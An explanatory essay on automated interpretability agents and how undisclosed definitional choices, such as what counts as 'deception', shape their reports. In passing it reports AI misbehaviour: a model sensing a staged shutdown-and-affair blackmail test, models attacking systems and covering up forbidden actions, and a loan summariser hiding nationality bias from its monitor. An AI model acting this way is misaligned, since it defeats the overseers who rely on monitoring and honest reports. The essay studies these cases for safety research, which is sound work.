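# Flagging conceptual assumptions in reports from automated interpretability agents for human review

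## Agents that run interpretability experiments, and the reports they write

Interpretability is the study of what information an AI model holds at each stage of its work and which of its parts produce a given behaviour. For most of the field's history, people ran the experiments by hand. An interpretability agent is an AI system that chooses and runs experiments on another model's internals or behaviour and writes up what it found. Its claims use words like "feature", "circuit" and "deception", whose meanings the data do not fully settle. A conceptual assumption is a view about what a term in a claim means, or about what would make the claim true, that the data leave open. Anyone who acts on an agent's report also relies on its conceptual assumptions, including those the agent never wrote down.

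Most of this research concerns transformers, the kind of network behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and holds a long list of numbers, an activation, for each token. The activations pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads carry information from one token's position to another, and blocks called MLPs (multilayer perceptrons) rework the information at each position separately. Every head and MLP adds its output to a running total. If h(0) stands for the input, the total after layer ℓ is

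h(ℓ) = h(0) + Σ [Attn(k) + MLP(k)], summed over layers k = 1 to ℓ.

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), explains that this sum matters because it lets researchers credit each component with its own contribution.

### The methods behind the reports

A probe is a simple test for whether activations carry some piece of information. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives a toy example with three neurons. The researcher runs the model on various texts about cats and averages the activations to get the "cat" direction, [0.8, 0, 0.35]. To test a new text, the researcher multiplies its activation by the cat direction, number by number, and adds the products. An activation of [0.7, 0.1, 0.3] scores about 0.67, and one of [0.1, 0.9, 0] scores 0.08. In practice, researchers usually fit the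 direction to labelled examples, and activations have thousands of numbers. A high score shows that the information is present but doesn't show that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues describe a natural follow-up for an agent whose probe finds gender in the activations, which is to push the activations along the probe's direction and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

Activation patching tests more directly whether a model uses the information a component carries. The experimenter runs the model on two prompts, inserts one component's output from the second run into the first, and measures how the prediction changes. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash et al., 2026) includes an example in its instructions to the agent. One prompt gives Paris as the capital of France and then asks for the capital of Italy. The other gives Vienna as the capital of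 Austria and asks about Germany. Suppose the experimenter replaces the activation at "Italy" with the one at "Austria". If "Vienna" becomes more likely, the component was carrying the identity of the country. If "Paris" becomes more likely, it was carrying a position, roughly "the country in the first sentence". Ablation is a cruder test in which the experimenter removes a component's output, by setting it to zero or to an average, and sees what the model can no longer do.

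A circuit is a part of the network that accounts for one behaviour. Barez and colleagues define it as a subgraph of the model's computational graph, with components or features as nodes and flows of information as edges. The best-known example is the circuit for indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the language model GPT-2 Small continues with "Mary". Researchers traced this to a set of attention heads. Some detect that "John" occurs twice, others turn attention away from the repeated name, and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the end of the sentence. The usual test is whether the circuit recovers the model's performance on a dataset of such sentences. Papers differ even on the IOI circuit's size. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues,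 2026) lists 26 heads, while Haklay and colleagues work from a list of 18.

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them awkward units of explanation. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary, h(x) ≈ Σ αᵢφᵢ, where φᵢ is a direction and αᵢ its strength on text x. Researchers call these directions features and hope that each stands for one concept. Barez and colleagues use "feature" more broadly, for any geometric structure in the activations that predicts a concept and causally affects its expression. A language model usually labels an SAE feature after seeing texts that activate it, and the label can be wrong. Parkhamchuk and Payne describe a feature that responds to nouns about television but that Delphi, a standard labelling tool, explained as the preposition "on".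 The case against single neurons is also disputed. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, whose work thezvi discusses in *I Can See Everything*, estimates that in one open model roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive or negative side) have one main function.

Other tools put activations into words. The simplest is the logit lens, which uses the model's last step to turn an activation from partway through the model into next-word probabilities. The Jacobian lens reads out intermediate concepts using the derivatives that link one stage of the computation to a later one, averaged over many token positions. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved the Jacobian lens mostly by discarding clusters of activations that gave poor readings.

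*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that explains a model's activations in whole sentences. Two copies of the target model are trained together. One turns an activation into a description, and the other rebuilds the activation from the description alone. The training rewards accurate rebuilding and does not explicitly reward faithful description, although the descriptions do become more informative during training. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* gives an example from the testing of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In a staged scenario, the model is given information that an engineer named Kyle plans to shut it down and is having an affair. It does not blackmail him, and its visible reasoning does not mention a test, but the description of its activations includes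 "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

### One agent, step by step

Haklay and colleagues built their agent to explain what each component of a circuit does, once someone has found the circuit. A person supplies the task, 20 prompts that exercise it and the list of components. The agent is Claude Opus 4.1 with long instructions and four tools, which return attention patterns (the tokens a head draws on), run the logit lens, patch activations and number the tokens in a prompt. It starts with attention patterns and logit-lens readings for 10 prompts and studies one component at a time.

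In each round, the agent interprets the latest results, writes three to five hypotheses and orders new experiments, stating the purpose of each. Its instructions require it to use patching, because observation alone cannot establish cause, and to invent prompts beyond the 20. In one published run, the agent studies head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9) of GPT-2 Small, which human researchers had identified as a name mover. The first results show that, at the final "to", the head attends to the person who is not giving. When Gregory gives, for example, it attends to Joseph with a weight of 0.81. The agent's five hypotheses include a mechanism specific to giving, a general search for the other person, and a crude rule about names early in the sentence. It then tries other verbs, reverses the names, adds a third person and runs patching experiments. The agent concludes that the head identifies human recipients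 in social interactions. It cites attention weights of 0.7 to 0.95, a drop of 0.08 to 0.16 in the probability of the right answer when the head is ablated, and the head's failure to respond to companies or celestial bodies.

Once every component has a description, the same model sorts the descriptions into groups with a shared function, separately for each token position and without new experiments. A judge model, GPT-5, then matches each explanation to one of the descriptions that human researchers published for that circuit. An explanation counts as correct if the matched description is for the group in which the researchers had placed the component. For six tasks, Haklay and colleagues applied the judge to single components and to whole groups, and measured, without the judge, how much the agent's groups overlap with the published ones.

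| Task | What the model has to do | Model | Circuit | Published groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Name the recipient | GPT-2 Small | 18 heads | 6 |
| IOI | Name the recipient | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 |
| Greater-than | Complete "from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year | GPT-2 Small | 8 heads, 4 MLPs | 2 |
| Acronyms | Supply the last letter of "CEO" | GPT-2 Small | 8 heads | 3 |
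| Coloured objects | Recall the colour of one listed object | GPT-2 Medium | 27 heads | 3 |
| Entity tracking | Recall which object is in a given box | LLaMA-7B | 64 heads | 4 |

The agent made 6,382 tool calls, averaging 14.2 calls over 4.5 rounds per component analysis. In a one-shot baseline, the same model received a fixed batch of results, with randomly chosen prompts for the patching, and wrote its explanation in a single pass. The agent and the baseline did about equally well. Both came fairly close to the human explanations, but neither matched them consistently.

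This parity is hard to interpret. Claude Opus 4.1 could list the IOI circuit in GPT-2 Small head by head without running any experiments. On entity tracking, it responded that it did not know the published work, but its guesses were often close to the published findings. Haklay and colleagues tested the role of memory by mixing noise into the IOI tool results. Scores barely changed at moderate noise levels, but both systems did much worse once the share of noise passed 70%, so memory alone cannot explain the scores. The judge also sees only the final explanation, so the agent gets no credit for testing its hypothesis on new prompts. The published answers are also an unreliable standard, because some of their labels, such as one "previous-token head", are open to dispute.

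They therefore added a check that needs no human answers. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should leave the model's output nearly unchanged. They used the size of these changes to compute a silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when the members of a group resemble one another more than they resemble outsiders. For IOI in GPT-2 Small, the published groups scored 0.21, the agent's averaged 0.03, the baseline's −0.08 and random groups −0.28. For entity tracking, the agent scored slightly lower than the baseline, at −0.13 against −0.09.

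Parkhamchuk and Payne found similar parity between an agent that labels SAE features and one-shot labeling. On 27 features, the agent's labels averaged 81.6%, against 83.8% for Delphi's one-shot labels and 67.6% for human experts' labels. To score a label, a language model uses it to predict which sentences or words activate the feature, and this method seems to give careful labels lower scores. For one feature, the label "The phrase 'so far'" scored 97.5% at picking out sentences, while a human label that also covered "thus far" and "to date" scored 59%. The agent had a tool for testing a feature's effect on the model's output but rarely used it, since the results did not raise its score. Both parity results come from 2025 models (this agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5), so they are weak evidence of what a current model would gain from autonomy.

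Khan and colleagues tested their agent, HyVE, on 84 small circuits built from known programs, so they could check its answers against how the circuits actually worked. The best results across four underlying models were 79% of components given the right role tag and 83% of tasks described correctly. Free-text descriptions of single components were less accurate, scoring at most 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1. The stronger models usually formed sensible hypotheses. The problems arose in testing, where plans were incomplete, code crashed and the agent left some hypotheses unresolved.

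### Agents that audit whole models

Auditing agents look for bad behaviour in a whole model, often without knowing what kind to expect. Anthropic described three of them in 2025. The first, an investigator, could chat with the target model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. Researchers tested it on a model they had trained to pursue a goal and keep it secret. The investigator found the goal in 13% of runs, and it tended to fixate on early hypotheses. Pooling the findings of many parallel runs raised the figure to 42%. The second agent wrote behavioural tests, which distinguished models with a planted behaviour from models without it in 88% of runs. The third held hundreds of probing conversations in parallel and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but it left a large number of transcripts for a person to review. Anthropic also used the investigator and the third agent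 on real models, and the system card for Claude 4 (the public document that accompanies a release) describes behaviours that the third agent found. The success rates were measured on planted behaviours, which may not resemble those that arise on their own.

By late 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team had turned from the long-term goal of fully understanding networks towards safety work that should produce results within 6 to 18 months, Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team wants to monitor models by reading their activations directly, because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic already runs production monitors built on tools that turn internal activity into text, though the team does not yet trust them as a primary line of defence. The team also helps to establish why Claude and other models have attacked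 real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and to explain the causes in public. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar turn towards practical work in December 2025, according to Smith in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

The evidence that access to a model's internals improves auditing agents is less clear than these plans suggest. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave agents their activation-to-text tool and asked them to investigate a deliberately misaligned model from start to finish. These agents beat the baselines and could succeed without access to the model's training data. But Barez and colleagues cite a study in which current tools of this type did not clearly help agents. Some interpretability agents don't use internals at all. They write prompts, read the target model's answers and use those answers to choose the next prompt.

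### The report and its readers

The finished report is short compared with the work behind it. HyVE returns a role tag and a brief note for each component, plus a description of the task the circuit performs. Haklay and colleagues' agent returns a summary of its evidence and a description of one to three sentences, and the grouping step uses only these. The prompts the agent invented, the raw tool results and the abandoned hypotheses stay in the log. For head 9.9, the agent ends by claiming "high accuracy across diverse prompts" but gives no accuracy figure or prompt count. Khan and colleagues mention that some researchers now build agents that check interpretability findings against the underlying code and data.

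The most obvious readers of these reports are other researchers, who adopt labels such as "name mover" and build on them. In an audit, the readers are safety staff, who review the transcripts, decide which findings are real and choose what belongs in the system card. Their conclusions influence whether a company releases a model, what it changes in training and which behaviours it tests for next time. After an incident, the public also learns about the findings, usually secondhand.

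Monitoring can require a human decision in the middle of an answer. Barez and colleagues sketch a system that breaks a model's activations into SAE features while the model writes, and traces how those features influence one another. If a feature for explosives begins to drive one for potassium nitrate, the system stops the output and requests human review. The reviewer then has to rely on feature labels written by a language model.

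## What a conceptual assumption is

A reviewer who doubts the feature label "explosives" can run the feature on thousands more texts and see how often it responds to bombs, mining charges and fireworks. But the reviewer can't learn from any number of texts whether fireworks should count as explosives, because that depends on what people want the word to mean. Any answer is a conceptual assumption, which is a view that the data don't determine.

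A definitional choice is the concrete setting, label, measure or threshold through which an experiment adopts a conceptual assumption. For example, someone who includes texts about fireworks among the positive examples for an "explosives" probe has adopted the broad meaning of the word, and every result from the probe depends on that meaning. An agent that copies a default threshold from a code library also adopts the assumption behind it, even if it is unaware of doing so.

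A little notation makes this exact. Let d stand for a set of definitional choices, and write d(x) = 1 if example x counts as an instance of the concept under those choices, and d(x) = 0 if it doesn't. On N examples, the agent reports the rate

p̂(d) = (1/N) Σ d(xᵢ), summed over i = 1 to N.

As N grows, this figure approaches p(d), the true rate under d. Two agents that make different choices of d can therefore report different rates even with unlimited data and no mistakes.

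### An invented audit

The following audit and its numbers are invented. A company requires staff to act before release if a model deceives users in more than 5% of conversations. An interpretability agent trains a probe on transcripts that people have labelled honest or deceptive. It then runs the probe on 1,000 new transcripts and reports deception in 6% of them. The report leaves out what the labellers counted as deception. For simplicity, suppose that the probe perfectly reproduces whichever definition the labellers use.

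| What counts as deception | Transcripts | Rate | Against the 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any false statement | 140 | 14% | Above |
| A false statement that the model represents as false | 60 | 6% | Above |
| A false statement that the model represents as false and makes in order to mislead | 15 | 1.5% | Below |

A model represents a statement as false, roughly, when it holds the information internally that the statement is false. The agent's 6% therefore leaves out 80 transcripts in which the model was simply wrong. It includes 45 in which the model "knew" better but wasn't trying to mislead anyone, for instance because it was playing a character. Staff who read only "6%" will act. But if the people who set the limit were worried about deliberate deceit, they needed the 1.5% figure, which did not require action under the limit.

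### Would more data settle it?

A conceptual assumption differs from ordinary statistical doubt in that more data of the same kind would not settle it. With 1,000 transcripts, the standard error of the 6% figure is √(0.06 × 0.94 / 1,000), or about 0.75 percentage points, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 4.5% to 7.5%, and the true rate could be below the limit. With 100,000 transcripts, the interval would shrink to between 5.85% and 6.15%, which would remove that doubt but leave the gap between 14% and 1.5%.

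Other problems also survive more data of the same kind, so the test needs a follow-up: what would settle the matter instead?

| Problem | How it could arise in the audit | Would more of the same data settle it? | What would? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling noise | Another 1,000 transcripts might have given 5% or 7% | Yes | More transcripts |
| Identification assumption | The agent suppresses the probe's direction, sees fewer false statements and concludes that the direction causes them | No | A different experiment, such as suppressing random directions |
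| Plain error | The code counts some transcripts twice | No | Correcting the code |
| Invented finding | The report cites a test that the agent never ran | No | Reading the log |
| Conceptual assumption | "Deception" could mean any false statement or only a deliberate one | No | A decision about what the word should mean |

Identification assumptions are the easiest to confuse with conceptual ones. An identification assumption is a condition about the world or the model that must hold for an experiment's result to support a causal claim. One proposed norm would have researchers disclose these conditions with every causal claim. Suppose an agent ablates an attention head, sees no change and concludes that the model doesn't use the head. This assumes that no other head took over its work. Repeating the ablation on more prompts would never reveal a takeover, but ablating both heads together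 could. A better experiment can test an identification assumption, but a conceptual assumption requires someone to decide what they want to know before any experiment can help.

The boundary between conceptual and empirical assumptions is not always sharp. An experiment can answer "Does the model represent this statement as false?" only after someone has defined what "represent" requires. A probe can answer it if the information only has to be readable, but not if the model must also use it. Data can also show that a choice between two definitions is harmless because both pick out the same transcripts.

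### Where the choices enter a claim

The choice of target concept usually has the widest effects, because it determines what every later step tries to measure. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) describes how this choice shaped research on introspection. Early studies of "self-knowledge" in language models measured whether a model's reports about itself were accurate. Philosophers pointed out that a model could be accurate by knowing about models in general, with no special access to its own states. Later experimenters therefore tested whether a model could predict its own behaviour better than a second model trained on its outputs. The philosophers Lederman and Mahowald have since distinguished noticing that someone has tampered with one's internal states from knowing what the tampering put there. In their view, Anthropic's introspection experiments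 establish only that models can notice tampering.

Researchers also have to choose a measure that stands for the concept. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) uses two for deception. It measures deceptive intention by comparing a model's performance on a pair of puzzles of similar difficulty, and treats a consistent gap as a sign of a hidden objective. It measures deceptive behaviour by checking whether the model's answer to a hard question conflicts with its answer to an easier follow-up that depends on the same fact. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) has the model rate how likely each of its answers is to be correct (b) and how strongly it would defend that answer (c), and uses the gap c − b to measure commitment beyond reported belief. The paper acknowledges that these ratings don't directly establish what the model believes. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with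 Multi-turn RL* (2025) compares measures by their correlation with human judgments of deception, and finds that its own, "belief misalignment", correlates better than four earlier ones. This is a sensible check, but it assumes that the human judges had the right concept in mind.

The same problem arises in work on circuits, which doesn't involve disputes about beliefs. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) measured performance on the IOI task by the difference between two logits, the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities. They generally prefer logits, which may be better at revealing components that work against the right answer. But a logit difference allows only one right answer and the greater-than task has many, so they used a difference in probabilities for that task.

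Thresholds turn a measurement into a yes or no. Tigges and colleagues defined a task's circuit as the smallest one that achieved at least 80% of the full model's performance. When they tracked the IOI circuit, they counted a head only if it scored above 10% on a test for its role and ablating it hurt performance. They concede that such thresholds "can be arbitrary" but defend theirs by noting that they applied them consistently throughout the model's training. This is a good defence of a claim about change over time, but it gives less support to a claim that a particular head has a particular role, which could fail at a threshold of 30%. Other researchers have measured how much circuits themselves change with such settings.

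The unit of analysis can change a result as much as the threshold does. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that use tools, judges each complete run as deceptive or not, so a run with ten misleading messages counts once. Suppose every transcript in the invented audit contains 20 statements, and each of the 60 deceptive transcripts contains one deceptive statement. The rate is then 6% per transcript but 0.3% per statement (60 out of 20,000). Inside a model, the unit might be a neuron, a direction, a head or a whole circuit. Cammarata's 90% estimate, for example, depends on counting poles rather than whole neurons. A claim that holds for a group can also fail for some of its members. In the entity-tracking circuit, human researchers had labelled 40 heads as "value fetchers", which retrieve the right object. Haklay and colleagues tested all 40 on 500 examples and found that some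 did not behave like value fetchers.

Every claim also covers some range of inputs, stated or not. Tigges and colleagues studied the IOI circuit with 70 generated sentences, and they note that nobody had yet described what name mover heads do across text in general. "This head moves names" may be true of IOI sentences but a poor description of what the head does on a recipe.

The last choice is the standard of explanation, meaning how much an account must cover and how simple it must be. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) looks for the least complex explanation that is faithful to the model's behaviour up to a threshold set by the user. Haklay and colleagues instructed their agent to find one "unified hypothesis" that explains a component's role in most prompts. If a head does one job in 60% of prompts and another in 40%, an agent following that instruction can describe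 the common job and treat the rest as exceptions. A strict faithfulness threshold would require it to describe both jobs.

### Head 2.6

One small published disagreement involves several of these choices. Haklay and colleagues report that Tigges and colleagues had described head 2.6 of Pythia-160M, a small open language model, as a "previous-token head" in the IOI circuit. Such a head copies information from each token to the next. In the IOI sentence that begins "When Mary and John went", it would copy "John" to "went", which helps later heads detect that "John" has appeared twice. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this pattern. Haklay and colleagues then checked 150 examples from the Pile, a large collection of text for training language models, and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them.

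If the examples are independent, the margin of error on the 42% figure is about 8 percentage points. Using 15,000 examples would reduce it to below 1 point but wouldn't settle the disagreement over whether 42% is enough. That score is poor for a head that supposedly does one thing, but it is well above chance, since a head that chose at random among 20 earlier tokens would pick the previous one 5% of the time.

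The choice of measure matters too. Tigges and colleagues define a previous-token score as the average share of attention that a head gives to the preceding token. Haklay and colleagues counted how often that token received the most attention. A head that always gives 35% of its attention to the previous token and 40% to some other token would average 35%, well above a 10% threshold, but the previous token would never receive the most. The count also depends on which tokens are included. The attention tool that Haklay and colleagues gave their agent leaves out the marker that opens each text, because heads often give it much of their attention. Including the marker could lower the previous token's count but never raise it.

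The two groups may also have been describing different inputs. The published role concerns IOI sentences, mainly at one position, just after the subject's first appearance. A head could play that role there every time and do something else in most ordinary text. But this probably doesn't explain the whole disagreement, because the agent's experiments began with IOI sentences and still showed no consistent pattern.

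Work on GPT-2 Small suggests that "previous-token head" is a loose term even where nobody disputes it. Heads 2.2 and 4.11 have this label in the model's circuit for indirect object identification (IOI). *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tests them on a variant of the IOI sentence that repeats the indirect object's name as well as the subject's. The heads attend more strongly to the preceding token when it is the subject than when it is the indirect object, so their attention depends on the token's identity as well as its position. In the circuit for completing acronyms, the same two heads are called "fuzzy previous token heads" because they attend to the capital letter of the previous word even when other tokens lie in between.

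Whether the label for head 2.6 is wrong depends on what it is meant to describe. It is a weak description of the head's behaviour in ordinary text. It may still describe what the head does at one position in IOI sentences, but the 150 examples don't test the head at that position. A report could avoid the dispute by giving the measure, the inputs and the percentage without the label.

### What "feature" means, and whether a network has one true set of parts

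Williams and colleagues point out that researchers use the word "feature" for two different things. Sometimes it means part of the model, such as a neuron or a direction in the activations, and sometimes it means a property of the input, such as a curve in an image or positive sentiment in a review. Philosophers call the internal part the vehicle and the thing it stands for the content. An agent that reports "three deception features" may have found three directions that all respond to the same kind of deception, or one direction for each of three kinds. The reader would draw different conclusions in each case about how many things a monitor has to watch.

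Even when the vehicle is clear, someone has to decide what determines its content. A direction that responds to both cats and cat-shaped cushions might represent cats or cat-shaped things. Williams and colleagues list several things the content might depend on: the inputs that activate the direction, its effect on the output, the training examples that shaped it or its relations to other representations. The SAE feature for "so far" raises a similar question, because the method that scored its labels was already based on the assumption that a feature's content is whatever helps a language model predict when the feature activates.

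Williams and colleagues also question the assumption that a network has a single natural set of parts for researchers to discover, which they call the One True Decomposition. They find it in phrases such as "ground truth network features" and in the metaphor of carving a network at its joints. The assumption affects how people interpret the results of sparse autoencoders, which can produce more, finer features or fewer, coarser ones depending on their settings. Someone who believes in one true decomposition will see this "feature splitting" as a defect in the tool, while others can treat the level of detail as a choice, like a biologist's choice to study organs or cells.

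The comparison with biology supports part of their case. Organs contain cells, so descriptions at the two levels are compatible, and the same may be true of a broad feature and the narrower ones it splits into. The comparison helps less when two autoencoders of the same size divide the same activations differently, because neither description is a more detailed version of the other. It does show that an agent can't assume a network has a privileged set of parts, though some networks may have one. A claim that a model "has 40 features for medicine" is therefore incomplete without the settings that produced that number.

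### What deception requires

Williams and colleagues set out the standard philosophical view that deceiving means intentionally causing someone to form a false belief, while lying means asserting something one does not believe. A footballer's feint deceives without any statement, and a novelist writes false sentences without lying. Both concepts require mental states, and it is controversial whether AI models have beliefs or intentions in the relevant sense.

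Some researchers respond by dropping that requirement. *AgentDecept* counts a run as deceptive if the model gives the user a materially misleading account of the task, its own actions or the result. It makes no claim about intent, and it excludes honest uncertainty and reliance on a corrupted tool result that the model had no reason to suspect. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) separates behavioural deception, which researchers usually measure by comparing outputs with the truth or with human judgments, from strategic deception, which requires evidence that the model was pursuing a goal. Behavioural definitions are easier to apply, but Williams and colleagues note that people hope interpretability will catch deception that behaviour does not reveal, and that this hope relies on a concept of deception that involves the model's internal states.

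Interpreting evidence about internal states also requires choosing definitions. Several research groups have trained probes that can classify statements as true or false from a model's activations, and one described its probe as extracting the model's "internal belief". The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann objected that information counts as a belief only if it drives behaviour in a suitable way. Later researchers added interventions to test for this. Herrmann and Levinstein now propose four criteria that a representation can meet to different degrees, so anyone who needs a yes-or-no answer has to choose a cut-off.

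*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) shows how hard it is to label real cases. The paper focuses on strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief to achieve something. It contrasts this with a stick insect's camouflage and with a dog that has learned to whine at the door because whining gets it into the garden. The dog's owner ends up with a false belief, but the dog may have no view about what the owner believes. One way to find out is to see whether the dog gives up when the owner is plainly sceptical.

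Smith and colleagues' examples from language models meet some of the definitions in the invented audit and not others. In one test, a system prompt told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company. Gemini then claimed to be Qwen and was very hard to talk out of it. The claim is false, so it counts under the broadest definition. Smith and colleagues think the prompt may have changed what the model believed, in which case the claim doesn't count under the other two. In another test, from a benchmark called MASK, Gemini 2.5 Pro played a guard who must tell the President whether secret documents are safe. It replied with stage directions about its ramrod posture and gave its word that the documents were safe. MASK would label the answer dishonest. But Gemini almost always dropped such characters when asked to stop role-playing, which suggests that it knew the scene was fictional.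 The answer probably counts as a known falsehood, but possibly not as an attempt to mislead anyone.

A third example contains no obvious false statement. Researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications, rewarding it for favouring certain nationalities and penalising it for mentioning nationality. It learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which the monitor did not catch. This could be a plan to conceal information or a reflex that training instilled. The case also shows that real definitions may not be nested like the three in the invented audit, where each stricter definition covers a subset of the transcripts covered by the previous one. A model that misleads by omission may deceive on purpose without saying anything false.

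Even an agreed definition of deception would leave open which deceptions matter. Williams and colleagues imagine three circuits that an agent might label "deceptive" because they all hold back information. One hides a capacity to write malware when it detects a regulator's test. Another withholds the home addresses of public figures. The third declines to diagnose chest pain and sends the user to emergency care. A developer would want to remove the first and keep the other two, but the label doesn't distinguish them.

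### Can usefulness settle these questions?

Many interpretability researchers would reply that they don't need the philosophy and can use whichever definition best supports prediction and intervention. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) states the underlying principle, from philosophical pragmatism, that two theories are equivalent for practical purposes if they yield identical predictions and interventions. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) propose a similar standard for the field, in which researchers judge interpretability by the decisions it enables outside the field and compare its methods with simpler ones such as prompting and fine-tuning.

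This reply works well for choices about units. A developer who wants a model to refuse fewer harmless requests can build sparse autoencoders at several sizes, steer the model with features from each, and keep the size that reduces those refusals with the least damage to other abilities. The developer doesn't have to decide which features are real. Williams and colleagues accept this, since they too would judge decompositions by how well they support causal understanding, prediction and intervention. Smith and colleagues similarly hold that a system has a belief to the extent that attributing the belief helps to predict its behaviour. They add that several attributions may fit equally well, with no deeper fact about which is right. Picking any one of them does no harm if they agree in every situation that matters.

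Deception is a harder case because testing a detector requires examples with trustworthy labels, and those labels depend on a definition of deception. In the invented audit, the agent could train three probes, one for each definition, and each could be perfectly accurate by its own labels, so accuracy would give no reason to prefer one. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers currently lack examples of strategic deception that they can label with confidence, so even someone who has chosen the strictest definition would struggle to check a probe against it.

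A pragmatist can answer that the agent should choose the definition that best predicts harm, not the most accurate one. This is a better proposal, but someone still has to choose which harm. The 14% figure is the relevant one if the worry is that users will act on false information, but 1.5% is closer if the worry is that a model will hide a dangerous ability from its developers. Orgad and colleagues acknowledge a similar dispute in their own field, where some researchers count only safety as a goal and others, including themselves, want to include performance.

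A concept's usefulness today is also limited evidence that it will be useful later. "The dog has a reflex" and "the dog has a plan" predict the same whining while the owner is trusting, and their predictions differ only when the owner turns sceptical. Two definitions of deception could likewise give the same results on every transcript a company has now but different results on a more capable model. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* also warns that undisciplined pragmatism can excuse vagueness and let researchers claim success on easy proxies.

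The pragmatic reply therefore works only if someone first specifies the use. To find the right definition, the agent in the audit needs to know what the people who set the 5% limit wanted to prevent, and it can't learn that by running more tests on the transcripts. This doesn't establish that the field needs professional philosophers, although the work on introspection suggests that they can improve an experiment.

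## How assumptions drop out of agents' reports

The people who set the 5% limit in the invented audit could have told the agent which kind of deception worried them, but only if they had known that it was choosing a definition for them. They may never find out, because such a choice can be lost at several points between the task prompt and the summary that staff read.

### From the prompt to the summary

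Suppose the staff ask how often the model "deceives users" and don't define the phrase. The agent needs labelled transcripts to train its probe, so it has a second language model mark any transcript in which the assistant says something it represents as false. It keeps the probe library's default threshold. Together, the labelling instruction and the threshold define deception fairly precisely, but in the report the agent mentions only "a probe trained on transcripts labelled for deception", and in the summary it gives a rate of 6%. The agent has made no error and hidden nothing on purpose, yet a reader of the summary can't tell that a different instruction or threshold could have produced a figure of 14% or 1.5%.

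Real prompts leave similar gaps. Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* describes a test in which researchers asked the company's agent, Scribe, to "find interesting SAE features" in a model of genomes. One feature it found responds to ribosomal RNA. Goodfire's researchers had already published that feature, so in this case the agent's idea of "interesting" matched theirs. Other words are riskier. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) had an agent determine whether a model has a dedicated circuit for representing uncertainty. The answer depends on how much else a circuit can do and still count as dedicated.

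*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes an example from ordinary machine learning in which an agent had to choose between two thresholds for a classifier without being told whether accuracy or recall (the share of true cases that the classifier catches) mattered more. It chose accuracy, which rose from 0.70 to 0.80, while recall fell from 1.00 to 0.33. A deception detector with that recall would miss about two-thirds of deceptive transcripts. The agent explained its assumption only in the final response, after it had delivered the result.

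Defaults are harder to notice because the agent uses them without making a choice it would have to explain. Haklay and colleagues' agent, for example, reports attention figures that all depend on its tool leaving out the opening marker. Labels from another model can also rely on a definition that the agent has never seen. An agent that searched a dictionary of SAE features for "television" would have missed the feature that Delphi had labelled as the preposition "on".

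### What disappears between code and prose

*ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) measured how many choices are left out when an analyst turns code into a written report. The analyses it used all asked whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to players of colour. In a 2018 study, 29 teams of researchers examined this question with the same dataset, and their odds ratios ranged from 0.89 (slightly lower odds) to 2.93 (nearly three times the odds). Another research group later gave the same data and question to AI agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, with instructions that ranged from neutral to looking for as much support as possible for the hypothesis. *ForkSCOPE* used 204 of these agent analyses and 19 from human teams that had deposited their code.

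The football question involves definitional choices much like those in interpretability. For example, an analyst has to decide how to treat players whose skin tone falls in the middle category. This choice is a fork, a point where an analysis can take only one of two or more defensible options.

ForkSCOPE uses language models to find such choices. A model first assigns every line of a script to either a decision or a named category of non-decisions, such as loading files or drawing plots. It also divides the entire written report into claims and other text, though one sentence may contain several claims. If any part of the script or report is left over, the program rejects the division and asks for another. The model then links each decision in the code to the claims that describe it. A decision with no linked claim is silent. If a claim describes a decision differently from the code, the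 program records a misalignment. Because the procedure accounts for every line, the program can count the silent decisions without a separate search.

The 223 analyses contained 3,946 decisions, about 18 each. Between 7 and 9% were silent, which works out at one or two per analysis.

Results looked much worse on a second measure, recall, which is the share of coded decisions that Balaji and colleagues could recover from the prose alone. Recall was about 0.64 for the agents' reports and 0.53 for the humans', so more than a third of the agents' decisions and nearly half of the humans' were missing from the prose. The decisions that human reports did mention also matched the code less often than those in the agents' reports, with agreement of 0.85 against 0.92.

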